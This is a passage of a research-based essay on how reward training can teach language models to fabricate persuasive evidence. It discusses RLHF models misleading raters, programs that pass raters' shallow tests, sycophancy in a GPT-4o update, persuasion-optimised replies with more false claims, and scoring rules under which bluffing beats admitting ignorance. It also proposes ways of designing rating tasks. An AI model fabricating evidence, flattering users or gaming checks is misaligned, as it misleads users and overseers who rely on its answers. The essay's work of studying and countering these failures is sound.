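Raters approved more answers after the model was trained, but hardly more of the answers were correct. The false approval rates cover only questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so they don't rise just because the trained model got different questions wrong.

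Greater leniency can't fully explain the results. Roughly half the answers in the reading task were right, so a rater who approved everything would have been wrong about half the time. With the task-specific reward model, raters were wrong 58.5% of the time, so they had also become worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. Raters didn't put in less effort either. They used the full three minutes for the reading task both before and after the model's training, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs.

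Raters' comments help explain why they were misled. Both versions of the model fabricated evidence, but the original model's evidence was sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical. On a question about funding for open-access journals, the trained model quoted a study with estimates in billions of dollars, which Wen and colleagues classify as fabricated. A rater agreed with the answer because the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct". In another case, a rater thought the trained model's fabricated quotation "directly states" that a character's disguise was good. The trained model also contradicted itself less often, so raters had less of a clue they had used to catch the original model's errors.

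The trained model's wrong programs were harder to read, so raters relied more on their own tests, which the programs often passed. One program passed all four of a rater's tests but only 26.8% of the benchmark's. Wen and colleagues gave examples of fabricated evidence but didn't report how often each version of the model fabricated it.

They also trained models on true correctness instead of the imperfect rewards. Correctness improved, and the false approval rate rose far less. This suggests that faults in the reward, rather than RLHF itself, were responsible for the larger rise.

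### A test without the story

Two years later, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026), published on the blog track of the machine learning conference ICLR, re-examined the code behind those results. It found that both reward models for the reading task received only the question, the two options and the language model's argument, without the story that the question was about. They could therefore learn what a good argument sounds like but could not check the argument against the story.

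The language model also saw little of each story, because the code cut it to 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o to check the shortened stories, and it classified 86–88% as lacking enough information to settle the question. In their own runs of the original code, the trained model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. With two options, that is right about half the time, so the model could improve its score only by arguing more convincingly.

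Chandna and colleagues then repaired the set-up for the Chatbot Arena reward model. They gave both models the full story, replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1, and had the model reason before it answered. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed at about 50% in the original experiment. The repaired version also flagged quotations that didn't match the story word for word, so the model could lose points for inventing one.

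These changes came together, so it is hard to say how much each contributed. In a further run, Chandna and colleagues kept the newer model but took the full story away again. Accuracy stayed close to chance, which shows how much the story mattered. In the original set-up, accuracy had fallen as the reward rose, but in this run it did not. This conflicts with their claim that the missing information entirely explains the fall. The information was still missing, so the change of model or of instructions must have played some part.

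They didn't repeat the human study, so nobody knows whether raters would find the repaired model's remaining errors more or less convincing. A model that is right 72% of the time could still be very persuasive when it is wrong. They also didn't rerun the programming task, or the reading task with the task-specific reward model, which had the same blind spot. In the programming task, the experiment's code cut off about a third of the prompts and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged the dense programs that raters found hard to read. But the simple tests used as the reward did check something real about each program, so the case against the programming result is weaker. That result is also weaker evidence about ratings, because the reward didn't use raters' verdicts.

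The original authors replied that they had withheld the story from the reward model on purpose. They argued that real raters can't check a long article in a few minutes, and that withholding the text simulates this limit. They added that common training software also truncates text, even if the largest companies can afford not to. They stood by their claim that the deception was unintended. Chandna and colleagues object that the paper never mentioned these choices, and point out that judges in the earlier research it drew on had other aids for checking arguments.

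The objection about disclosure is fair, because the paper presented its training as standard practice. But the set-up is less artificial than the word "bug" suggests. In the original experiment, the model was given a tenth of the story and the reward model was given none of it. A chatbot without the inspection report, trained on the choices of raters who also lack it, is in much the same position. The original experiment is reasonable evidence about that situation, and the repaired one shows that the same kind of training can reward accuracy when the source is available.

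### When a biased reward changes little

A model trained against a biased reward model doesn't always pick up the bias. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a small Llama model with one of the reward models that penalised hesitant answers. The Llama model's accuracy and expressed confidence didn't change. But when they added a penalty for length, it became overconfident and answered fewer open trivia questions correctly, though its score on multiple-choice questions stayed the same.

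Lamparth and colleagues conclude that the length penalty closed off one way of raising the score, so training pushed the model toward another. The penalty may also discourage expressions of doubt more directly, because they take up words. Either way, a company that trains its model to be brief might make the model's unsupported claims sound more certain, and it wouldn't notice if it measured only length.

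Results for sycophancy were also mixed. Sharma and colleagues generated up to 32 answers to each prompt and used the Claude 2 reward model to pick the best. With this method, the model repeated users' mistakes less often. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, however, the model's feedback became warmer on work that users said they liked, and it more often accepted users' mistaken claims about who wrote a poem.

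A reward model that usually scores truthful answers higher can still select many false ones. In the experiment on misconceptions, using the Claude 2 reward model to pick the best of 4,096 answers made answers more truthful overall. But for the hardest misconceptions, about 75% of the selected answers still agreed with the misconception. A reward model that always scored truthful answers higher would have reduced this to about 25%, so the Claude 2 reward model often selected a false answer when a truthful one was available.

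Some companies replace human raters with AI judges, which follow written criteria. Bhattacharjee and colleagues looked for values, such as empathy and supportiveness, that might lead a judge to favour agreement. They trained one small model on criteria that emphasised these values and another on criteria that played them down. The first model's rate of inappropriate agreement was 2.95 percentage points higher. This effect is modest, given that the researchers chose the values because they seemed likely to encourage agreement. Randomly chosen values raised the rate in some cases and lowered it in others.

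### Feedback from users

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

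The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users sometimes give better ratings to answers that agree with them, so the new reward probably made the problem worse. This was the company's early assessment, and it couldn't isolate the effect of the ratings because the update also changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself.

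OpenAI's checks failed for a related reason. A model that has learned to please users will tend to do well in a test of whether users are pleased. Before the release, a small number of users tried the model and seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because the users' response was positive. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy at that stage.

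Chandna and colleagues consider it clear that training on user feedback can produce misleading models, and they distinguish this from training on paid annotators' judgments. The distinction makes sense for sycophancy, because someone who wants support for a bad decision may reward the model for giving it, while a rater has no stake in the decision. It matters less for the bridge question. The engineer wants the truth but might still give the 7 mm answer a thumbs-up because it looks precise, much as a rater would. If the crew later finds no crack at pier 3, the engineer could report the error, but by then the feedback on the original answer has probably been collected.

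### Training to change minds

Belief is a more direct measure than approval of how convincing a model is. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had nearly 77,000 people in the UK discuss political issues with language models that tried to persuade them. They measured how much people's opinions changed and checked more than 466,000 of the models' claims, mostly with a language model whose ratings correlated closely with those of professional fact-checkers.

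Researchers trained a reward model on about 56,000 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. The language model then wrote at least 12 replies at each turn, and the reward model picked one. With two open models from the Llama family, this increased persuasion by 2.32 percentage points and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.22 points. Picking replies this way doesn't alter the language model itself, but it favours high-scoring answers much as RLHF does. Training the models to imitate successful conversations instead raised accuracy by 4.89 points and didn't significantly change persuasion.

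The reward model seems to have favoured replies with more information, since the chosen ones contained more checkable claims. Across the study's prompting strategies, each additional claim was associated with a further 0.30-point shift in opinion. When told to focus on facts and evidence, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than ten under other instructions, but the share that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. Inaccurate claims therefore rose from at most about two per conversation to more than nine.

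But being false did not make claims detectably more persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a large Llama model to use fabricated information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. Across the study, inaccurate claims also had no extra effect once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. This fits the smaller debate experiment, in which invented statistics made almost no difference. People seem to respond to the amount of apparently relevant information, and models run short of accurate claims sooner than inaccurate ones. A reward model trained on such human ratings could therefore increase fabrication even if it never scored a false claim above a true one.

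### How far the argument holds

There is good evidence that paid raters approve fabrications and that reward models learn some of the raters' biases and exaggerate others. The evidence that training then makes errors more convincing is weaker. In the reading task, it comes from models that had no access to most of the story and reward models that had no access to any of it. A similar result is plausible for questions like the one about the bridge, but it shouldn't be assumed whenever the source is in the prompt. The programming result raises the same concern about rewards based on shallow checks.

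The case is stronger for feedback from users, because a company observed the problem in a released product and partly blamed the ratings. But that problem was excessive agreement, and users' ratings may not affect invented detail in the same way. The experiment on rewards based on persuasion measured both belief and accuracy in real conversations. Accuracy fell, though only slightly in the controlled test of the reward model.

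None of the RLHF experiments counted invented details before and after training. A better test would train two models, one with the inspection reports available to the model, its raters and its reward model, and one with the reports withheld from all three. Both models would then answer questions about bridges whose reports they couldn't open. If the argument is right, the model trained without reports should invent more cracks, and raters should approve more of them.

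## How to design the rating task

Showing raters a source isn't enough, as Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers demonstrated. A rating task has to make people consult it before they settle on a favourite answer. One way to do this combines steps from several research projects:

1. Match raters to subjects they know.
2. Show the source beside the answer.
3. Split the answer into atomic claims, the smallest parts that someone can check separately.
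4. Have raters mark each claim as supported by the source, contradicted by it or not found in it.
5. Only then ask which answer is better.

Nobody seems to have tested the full procedure against ordinary ratings. The evidence for its parts ranges from measured gains to common sense.

### Early projects that showed raters the evidence

*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) describes an OpenAI model that searched the web and quoted passages to support its answers. For each of two answers, raters judged how trustworthy the sources were and marked how well they supported each claim, then compared the answers. They did no research of their own. A claim counted as supported if a reliable reference backed it up or if it was common knowledge.

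Each comparison took about ten minutes, so the project's 21,548 comparisons must have taken roughly 3,600 hours. But for most of the project, raters had to complete every part only 10% of the time, and otherwise could skip to the final comparison. Training used only that final choice. The raters agreed with one another 73% of the time, about the same as InstructGPT's raters, who usually had no references. The tasks were too different for a fair comparison, but the references didn't obviously increase agreement.

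Raters for DeepMind's GopherCite had a stricter rule, which was to use only the word-for-word quotation that came with each answer (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022, *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*). They marked whether the answer was a plausible reply and whether the quotation was enough to convince them that all of the answer was true. If only one answer passed both tests, the instructions told them to prefer it.

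DeepMind's next system, Sparrow, extended this to conversations. In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022), raters answered similar questions about every reply before choosing one. When the best version gave evidence, they judged 78% of its replies both plausible and supported. FActScore, a measure from 2023, split model-written biographies into atomic claims and counted how many Wikipedia supported, without comparing responses.

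These projects showed that paid raters can do this kind of work. They didn't measure how many more fabrications the raters caught as a result.

### Choosing raters

Raters can know a subject well and still misjudge many claims about it. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) recruited PhD students to check long AI-written research reports. The students had published on the subjects, wrote the research questions themselves and picked the reports they felt most confident about. The researchers hid 143 claims whose correct labels they knew in the final test set, including 120 with planted errors. Working alone, the students labelled only 60.8% of these 143 claims correctly, although they reported high confidence.

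Raters probably do worse outside their specialism. In a pilot, Huang and colleagues noticed that an expert on one branch of language-model research was often slower and less accurate on a neighbouring branch. They also noticed that senior academics were often less attuned to fine details than current PhD students. The paper gives no figures for either observation. For the bridge question, these observations suggest looking for someone who reads inspection reports every week, who may not be the most senior engineer available.

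Selecting raters by how well they do the task is cheaper. Menick and colleagues gave 100 crowdworkers 20 comparisons that the researchers had already rated, and kept the 24 who met an 85% threshold for agreement with them. After three more rounds they had a pool of 113. This method needs about four candidates for every rater hired, and it selects people who share the researchers' blind spots. Researchers can avoid the second problem by using items in which they planted the fabrications themselves, so that they know which claims are fabricated.

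### How much of the source to show

A short quotation is quick to read, but it lets the model choose which evidence the rater sees. Nakano and colleagues warned that their procedure rewards a model for picking references that raters will find convincing, even if those references misrepresent the evidence as a whole. Suppose a model's answer is that the bridge's piers are sound, supported by a line from the report's summary, "no urgent defects found". The quotation is real and relevant, but a rater who sees only that line won't learn about the crack in section 4.

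Showing raters the whole report, opened at the passage the model cites and with a search box, is safer. They won't usually need to read all of it. In *VeriTrail* (2025), annotators needed the full set of articles for only 13% of claims. Raters can therefore start with a few likely passages and open the rest if those don't settle the question. Where possible, the model being rated should not choose those passages.

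### Splitting an answer without changing its meaning

An answer can be right on the main point and wrong in its details, which a single verdict on the whole answer would hide. *Halluscoring 2026* (Alansari, Bouchekif and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an answer about Islamic texts that is correct overall but has the wrong verse number or misattributes a quotation. *HalluScore* (Alansari and Luqman, 2026) has a separate label, "partial hallucination", for answers that address the question but add invented facts.

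The sentence "The inspector found a 3 mm crack at pier 2, recorded in section 6" makes at least four claims: there is a crack, it is 3 mm wide, it is at pier 2, and section 6 records it. Only the last is wrong. A rater who marks each claim separately records what the model got right as well as what it got wrong.

People don't agree on how to split text into claims. In *Dissecting Atomic Facts* (2025), people and language models did this with German administrative documents, and agreement still varied widely after the researchers had revised their detailed guidelines several times. Asking raters to highlight errors wherever they see them doesn't solve the problem. In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), two groups of people did this with the same texts. Even when any overlap counted as a match, their agreement score was about 0.3, where 1 means full agreement.

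The simplest remedy is to split each answer into claims once and give all raters the same list, so that they can disagree only about whether the claims are supported. Huang and colleagues instead labeled whole sentences, marking a sentence as contradicted or inconclusive if any part of it was. This is quicker to set up, but it would give the sentence about section 6 the same label as the 7 mm answer.

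Splitting can also produce claims that aren't in the answer. Suppose an answer contains the sentence "If the crack has grown past 5 mm, the lane should close." A careless split produces the claim "The crack has grown past 5 mm", which a rater would rightly mark as unsupported, although the answer gave it only as a condition. Pronouns can also make a claim ambiguous. If an answer discusses two bridges and a claim begins with "it", the rater may not know which bridge is meant.

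Recent studies therefore show annotators the context around each claim. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026), annotators read the question and the full answer before labelling a claim. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026), they saw the sentence each claim came from and the sentences on either side. Neither study measured how many mistakes this prevented, but highlighting a claim inside the original answer takes almost no extra work.

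### Supported, contradicted or not found

The three labels separate errors that a single "wrong" label would combine. A rater with the inspection report open would mark "pier 3" in the 7 mm answer as "contradicted", because the crack is at pier 2 according to section 4. If the report doesn't give the date of 14 March, the right label for it is "not found". Both details are fabrications if the model had no source for them, but the date might still be true.

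Some evidence suggests that narrow questions make raters more consistent. Glaese and colleagues asked raters either whether a conversation broke any of several specific rules about harm or whether it was harmful in general. Agreement was 0.53 for the specific rules and 0.37 for the general question, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The rules covered matters such as threats and stereotypes, so extending this result to factual claims is an inference.

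*Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* used three annotators per claim, at a cost of about $7.50. Two more people later relabelled 50 claims, and all three sets of labels agreed on 94% of them. These two received the passage that the original annotators had used, so the result shows that people agree about what a given passage supports, but not that they would all have found the same passage.

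When the original annotators disagreed, a verdict of "supported" or "contradicted" took precedence over "not enough information" because it came with evidence. This rule makes sense when one annotator found a passage the others missed, but it also means that one lenient annotator can overrule two careful ones.

Raters are sometimes this lenient. Asked why Swiss watches are so sought after, GopherCite answered that they "cover the entire price range" and quoted a web page that said the same. The page gave no reason for the watches' popularity, but the answer's recorded rating was "supported". Another question asked for a town in West Yorkshire on the River Aire with a rugby league team. GopherCite answered Castleford and quoted a sentence that confirmed only the rugby team, and the recorded rating was "not supported". Raters can evidently notice when the evidence falls short, but they don't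 do so reliably.

Overstatement is harder to spot than a missing fact. *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) compared people's labels with those of language models. Out of 102 claims, one model flagged 12 that a human annotator had accepted. The researchers attribute this to the model applying a stricter standard to overstated claims, while the annotator accepted borderline ones.

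### Two questions to add

For each claim they mark as supported, raters should also answer "Which passage supports this?" by highlighting the passage. This step is meant to catch invented details, since a rater can't highlight a 7 mm crack in a report that doesn't mention one. It also gives a rater who highlights the sentence about Swiss prices another chance to notice that the sentence explains nothing. A second person can check a highlighted passage in seconds.

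The other question, "Would this sentence fit another document equally well?", is meant to detect empty generality. It adapts the question Greene asked his students about their personality sketches. If the neighbouring bridge's report is available, the rater can check whether the sentence fits that report instead of imagining another bridge.

| Answer | Which passage supports this? | Would it fit another bridge's report? |
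|---|---|---|
| 3 mm answer | Section 4 | Almost none |
| Cracking answer | Section 4 | Some |
| 7 mm answer | None | Almost none |
| Wear answer | None, or a vague remark | Nearly all |

Raters need both questions, because the 7 mm answer passes the second and the wear answer might pass the first. They should apply the second question only to sentences meant to answer the user. An explanation of what a pier is may be useful even though it would suit any bridge.

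The case for asking both questions rests on reasoning. Several projects have asked annotators for evidence or a written justification, but none compared the results with those of annotators who didn't have to give either. The question about other documents appears to be untested on model answers.

### Letting raters say they can't tell

"Not found" should mean that the rater looked through the source and the claim wasn't there. Raters also need a "cannot verify" option for when the file won't open, they don't understand the subject well enough or they run out of time. Without it, they have to guess, and their guesses can't be told apart from verdicts based on checking the source.

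Raters' uncertainty is worth recording because a second rater's time is probably best spent on the claims they are unsure about. In *VeriTrail*, agreement between annotators fell to 0.38 on claims where at least one of them had reported being unsure. Some of these disagreements were mistakes, but others came from reasonable differences in how people read the claim or the evidence.

Raters can also overuse a "cannot verify" option. Nakano and colleagues originally gave raters a similar option, to flag questions that made no sense or shouldn't be answered, but removed it because they felt raters were using it too often. It may be better to keep the option, ask raters for a reason when they use it, and seed the task with some claims that are easy to verify. A rater who marks these "cannot verify" is probably avoiding the work. Claims that remain unverified should go to another rater, and shouldn't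 count for or against the answer in the meantime.

### Asking for the preference last

Raters should have the marks for both answers in front of them when they choose one. Checking first may change their choice, as Hosking and colleagues' results suggested, and it makes them read to the end. Lambert lists "prefix bias", the excessive influence of an answer's beginning on the choice, among the known faults of preference data.

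Seeing an answer can also change a rater's idea of what it needed. Sparrow's raters decided before reading a reply whether it should come with evidence. When they had said yes and Sparrow provided none, they changed their minds 51% of the time after reading the reply. They may have been right to, but this is a reason to settle the criteria before anyone sees the answers.

The instructions must also tell raters how to use the marks. Nakano and colleagues put unsupported information first in their priorities, ahead of whether the answer addressed the question. The experiments with false ChatGPT answers suggest that raters need such a rule. Under it, "I can't find the report" ranks above the 7 mm answer. It should also rank above the wear answer, since the engineer at least learns to look elsewhere.

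### Gains from a second look

The best measured gains come from studies where people reviewed proposed verdicts together with evidence. *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025) started from summaries that people had already checked for errors. A language model suggested further errors, and annotators decided which were real. Of 500 summaries originally labeled consistent, 128 turned out to contain errors. Two people who reviewed the same 150 examples agreed on 88% of them.

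Huang and colleagues had their PhD students do three more rounds, in which the students could accept or reject verdicts and evidence from an AI agent. The agents improved from round to round. Accuracy on the hidden claims rose from 60.8% to 80.4% after the first of these rounds and to 90.9% after the last. The three extra rounds took about a third of the total expert time, because each round had fewer disagreements to settle.

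In the first review, looking at evidence helped the students choose between their own verdict and the agent's, but it didn't help them find errors that both had missed. The students had originally got 56 of the 143 claims wrong, and they corrected 32 of these. The agent misled them on four claims they had got right, but they resisted its mistakes on another 19. They corrected none of the 16 claims that both they and the agent had got wrong.

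The students may have improved partly by becoming stricter. Because 120 of the 143 hidden claims contained planted errors, a student who rejected everything would have scored 84%. The students' final score was higher, at 90.9%, and they also approved fewer planted errors. At the start, they approved at least 33 of the 120 (28%), even if they also wrongly rejected all 23 sound claims. By the end, they made only 13 mistakes in total, so they approved at most 13 of the 120 (11%).

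The study had no control group that looked at the claims again without the agents' evidence. Some of the gain may therefore have come from more time and another try.

### How many claims to check

Checking every claim is expensive. At $7.50 a claim, an answer with 20 claims costs $150 to check, and a pair of such answers costs $300. Lambert's example of a smaller contract for preference data, about $500,000, would pay for fewer than 1,700 such pairs. Raters who already have the right report open should cost less than annotators who verify claims from scratch, but long answers will still take a lot of time to check.

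Raters can check a random sample instead. Suppose 3 of the 20 claims are fabrications and a rater checks 5. The chance that all 5 are sound is

17/20 × 16/19 × 15/18 × 14/17 × 13/16 ≈ 0.40

so the rater will come across at least one fabrication 60% of the time. In general, for an answer with N claims, k of them fabricated, a sample of n contains at least one fabrication with probability

1 − C(N − k, n) / C(N, n)

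where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. With a sample of 10, the chance rises to 89%.

These figures assume that raters recognise every fabrication they check. The last column of the table assumes that they miss a quarter, as the imaginary raters who had the source did in the earlier test.

| Claims checked, out of 20 | 1 fabrication | 3 fabrications | 3 fabrications, a quarter missed |
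|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25% | 60% | 48% |
| 10 | 50% | 89% | 77% |
| 15 | 75% | 99% | 92% |

A sample of five claims is useful for comparing models over hundreds of answers, but weak evidence about any single answer. If an answer contains three fabrications, the sample will miss all of them 40% of the time. An engineer deciding whether to close a lane should check every claim the decision depends on.

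Sampling can be more efficient if it concentrates on risky claims, as Huang and colleagues' did. Suppose that 8 of the 20 claims contain a number, date or name, and that all 3 fabrications are among them. Checking 5 of those 8 at random finds at least one fabrication 98% of the time. Checking 4 of the 8 and 1 of the other 12 still does so 93% of the time, and leaves neither group entirely unchecked. Software should draw the sample, because raters may pick whatever is easiest to look up.

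### Time and fatigue

WebGPT comparisons took ten minutes each, more than three times as long as Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers typically spent on a pair. Research reports take much longer. Huang and colleagues' project needed over 400 hours for 944 claims, or about 25 minutes per claim across all rounds, and a single difficult claim could take hours.

No single time limit suits all of these tasks, so a project can time a few careful people on a sample of real items, with the source open, and set a limit that lets most raters finish. Nakano and colleagues paid by the hour instead of by the task, which removes the incentive to rush. Both precautions are sensible, but none of these studies tested how the time limit or the form of payment affects accuracy.

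The evidence on fatigue is also thin. In Huang and colleagues' pilot, annotators concentrated well on the first several claims but got worse as the report went on. The researchers responded with an interface that let annotators save their progress and return later. To limit fatigue, Glaese and colleagues had each rater check at most five rules per conversation. Neither paper reports how much accuracy fell or how much these measures helped.

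A project can test whether its rating sessions are too long by planting known fabrications at random points in them. If raters catch 70% of the fabrications in the first half hour and 50% in the third half hour, the sessions are too long.

### Giving both answers the same tone

If assertive wording hides errors, one remedy is to rewrite both answers in the same plain style before raters see them. Two teams did something similar to make comparisons with Reddit answers fairer. Menick and colleagues put GopherCite's answers and the Reddit answers into a common format, with matching citations and similar lengths. Nakano and colleagues removed WebGPT's citations, but admitted that the difference in style still made the test less blind. Neither team tested whether raters caught more errors as a result.

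Rewriting can turn a guess into a fabrication, for example by shortening "about 7 mm, though I haven't seen the report" to "7 mm". Someone should check that each rewrite contains the same claims and expressions of doubt as the original. The raters' choice between the rewrites can then serve as the label for the original pair in training. The reward model's training data will still include the assertive wording, but that wording won't have influenced the raters' choices.

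### Pay and feedback

It is better to pay raters for correct verdicts on seeded items, both fabricated and grounded, than for each error they catch. Paying per error encourages them to report errors that aren't there. Suppose a batch contains ten fabricated and ten grounded items, and each correct verdict earns 50 cents. Someone who rejects everything gets $5, the same as they could expect from guessing. Someone who catches 75% of the fabrications and accepts 85% of the grounded items gets $8 on average.

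Incentives can't make up for missing evidence. Huang and colleagues told their PhD students that full payment, averaging about $30 an hour, depended on passing hidden tests. The students still got only 60.8% right when they worked alone. They might have done worse without the incentive, since the study had no comparison group that was paid differently.

Giving raters feedback may help, because otherwise they never learn which fabrications they approved. Menick and colleagues gave raters four practice examples before each experiment, then revealed the right answers with an explanation. The team excluded data from people who got fewer than three right, and about 85% passed. It didn't report whether the explanations improved later ratings.

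The same could be done throughout a project. After each batch, raters would see the fabrications they missed, with the relevant passage highlighted. Those items then need replacing, since raters will remember them. It makes sense to begin early. Lambert describes contracts that deliver data in weekly batches over about six weeks, and expects teams to throw out more of the early data than the later.

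### Raters who contradict themselves

Some raters give different answers to the same question. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for people who had scored identical or similar items more than once. One person scored the same reply to a simple greeting at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. Another rated the harm of two differently worded requests for the same way to sabotage a nuclear reactor at 100 and 0.

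These are extreme cases, but milder ones are common. In one dataset, when the same person rated two near-identical items, the ratings differed by at least 15 points 20% of the time. In a second dataset, about harmful requests, ratings of equivalent pairs differed by more than 30 points 17% of the time. Removing the most inconsistent raters from the second dataset changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. A verdict can therefore depend on who is in the pool, although this doesn't prove that the remaining raters were right.

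Raters' demographics, politics and psychological traits explained little or none of the inconsistency, so a project can't easily screen out inconsistent raters in advance. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest showing raters a few of the same items again some weeks later as a cheap check.

These data concern harm and general quality, on which people may have no settled view, rather than factual questions such as whether section 4 mentions pier 2. When Huang and colleagues' experts relabelled claims about a month later, they gave the same verdict 92.7% of the time, though they could see the AI agents' verdicts and evidence. Raters' marks on individual claims may therefore be more consistent than their final preference.

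Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that consistency checks can also miss a rater who understands "helpful" differently from everyone else but applies that meaning consistently. Similarly, someone who thinks any passage about cracks supports any claim about cracks will give the same wrong verdict every time, and only a seeded item will reveal the error.

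## How to score answers so that invention does not pay

Even a careful rating task will miss some fabrications. Whether a model learns to fabricate details also depends on the reward for an undetected fabrication, the penalty for a detected one, and the reward for answering "I don't know."

### When bluffing beats admitting ignorance

Suppose a model can't open the inspection report. It can say so, an honest hedge for which raters give it h points. Or it can guess, with a chance q of being right. Raters catch a wrong guess with probability d, so 1 − d is their false approval rate. An approved answer earns 1 point whether or not it is right, and a caught one loses λ points. On average the guess earns

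q + (1 − q)[(1 − d) − λd]

The first term comes from right guesses. The second comes from wrong ones, some of which pass for full marks while others cost λ.

In this example, q = 0.3, d = 0.4 and h = 0.6. A guess that some pier is cracked would be right in about 30% of the imagined hundred reports, and the imaginary raters who had no report also caught 40% of fabrications. With no penalty, bluffing earns 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.72, which beats the 0.6 for hedging even though the guess is wrong 70% of the time. A penalty reduces the bluff's score to 0.72 − 0.28λ, so hedging wins once λ exceeds about 0.43. Better checking can also make hedging win without a penalty, because the bluff's score of 1 − 0.7d drops below 0.6 once raters catch more than about 57% of wrong guesses.

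The penalty needed also depends on h, the score for a hedge. Most of Bar-Or Nirman and colleagues' participants preferred a known falsehood to an admission of ignorance, so real raters may set h low. If they give the hedge only 0.3, the penalty has to exceed 1.5.

The formula simplifies to 1 − (1 − q)(1 + λ)d. Because the penalty and the catch rate multiply, the fewer errors raters catch, the harsher the penalty must be to make bluffing unprofitable. Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers caught perhaps 9% of the factual errors in assertive answers. With q and h as before, raters like that would require a penalty of more than 5.

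But the formula doesn't account for raters rejecting some correct answers. With a penalty that large, a model that *had* read the report would score higher by hedging if raters wrongly rejected more than about 6% of its answers. The imaginary raters who had been warned about invented details rejected 30% of grounded answers. For them, even a penalty of 0.43 is too high, since a correct answer earns 0.70 − 0.30 × 0.43 ≈ 0.57 and the hedge earns 0.6. Training on those scores would teach the model to refuse questions it can answer, so it makes sense to improve the checking before raising the penalty.

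### Stating the price of a wrong answer

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, looked at ten popular benchmarks and found that nine marked answers either right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". Under that rule a guess can gain a point and can't lose one, so abstaining is never the best choice. The tenth gave partial credit, but its marking guide could still score "I don't know" below a fair answer containing hallucinations.

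This kind of marking also rewards specific bluffs. A student who doesn't know a date gets nothing for "sometime in autumn" but might earn the mark by guessing "September 30". When Kalai and colleagues asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" traces the errors to an earlier stage, when a model learns from text. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one it hasn't learned. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the paper predicts that the model will get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong at that stage. Later training could teach it to admit ignorance, but tests that reward guessing discourage this.

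Their remedy is to put a confidence threshold t in the question's instructions. The model should answer only if it is more than t confident, because a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t). Answering then pays when

q − (1 − q) · t/(1 − t) > 0

Multiplying through by 1 − t gives q − qt − t + qt > 0, or simply q > t. A threshold of 0.5 means a penalty of 1, and 0.9 means a penalty of 9. (For 0.75 the paper prints a penalty of 2, but the formula gives 3.)

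Kalai and colleagues assume that the grader recognises every wrong answer. If raters catch only a share d of wrong answers and give the rest full marks, answering scores better on average than abstaining whenever q > 1 − (1 − t)/d. The last column below shows the results when raters catch 40%.

| Stated threshold | Penalty | Answering pays above, all errors caught | Answering pays above, 40% caught |
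|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 50% | 0% |
| 0.75 | 3 | 75% | 37.5% |
| 0.9 | 9 | 90% | 75% |

With such raters, a stated threshold of 50% makes every guess worthwhile. To get a model to abstain when it is less than 75% confident, the developer would have to apply the penalty for a 90% threshold, and would again risk punishing correct answers that raters mistakenly reject. The rule therefore works best for questions with an answer key.

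Writing the threshold t into the question also lets the same model be cautious or bold as the question requires. If the penalty is hidden, a cautious model scores better under some penalties and a bold one under others, and nobody can say which is right. A tester can check whether a model adjusts by changing t and seeing whether its error rate changes.

Models respond to such instructions to some extent. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) studied Gemma 27B, an open Google model, and found that it abstained more often as the stated threshold rose. Without a stated threshold, it kept answering until its confidence fell to about 39%. That cutoff would be sensible under Kalai and colleagues' formula if the penalty for a wrong answer were 0.63 points, which is far too small for an engineer who may send a crew to the wrong pier because of that answer.

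Training models to follow a stated threshold has proved harder. According to *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026), several methods reward correct answers, penalise errors and allow abstention, but they fix one level of risk tolerance during training. An earlier attempt varied the threshold in the prompt, but this did not produce distinct behaviour at different thresholds. The paper's method trains the model to use the threshold directly when deciding whether to answer or abstain, so no separate rule is needed to convert a confidence score into a decision.

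### Paying for supported claims

A single right-or-wrong mark doesn't suit a long answer, which may contain twenty claims. Developers can instead build the reward from marks on each claim. Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) developed *FLAME*, one of the fuller early attempts at this, because ordinary rewards favoured longer, more detailed answers with more false claims.

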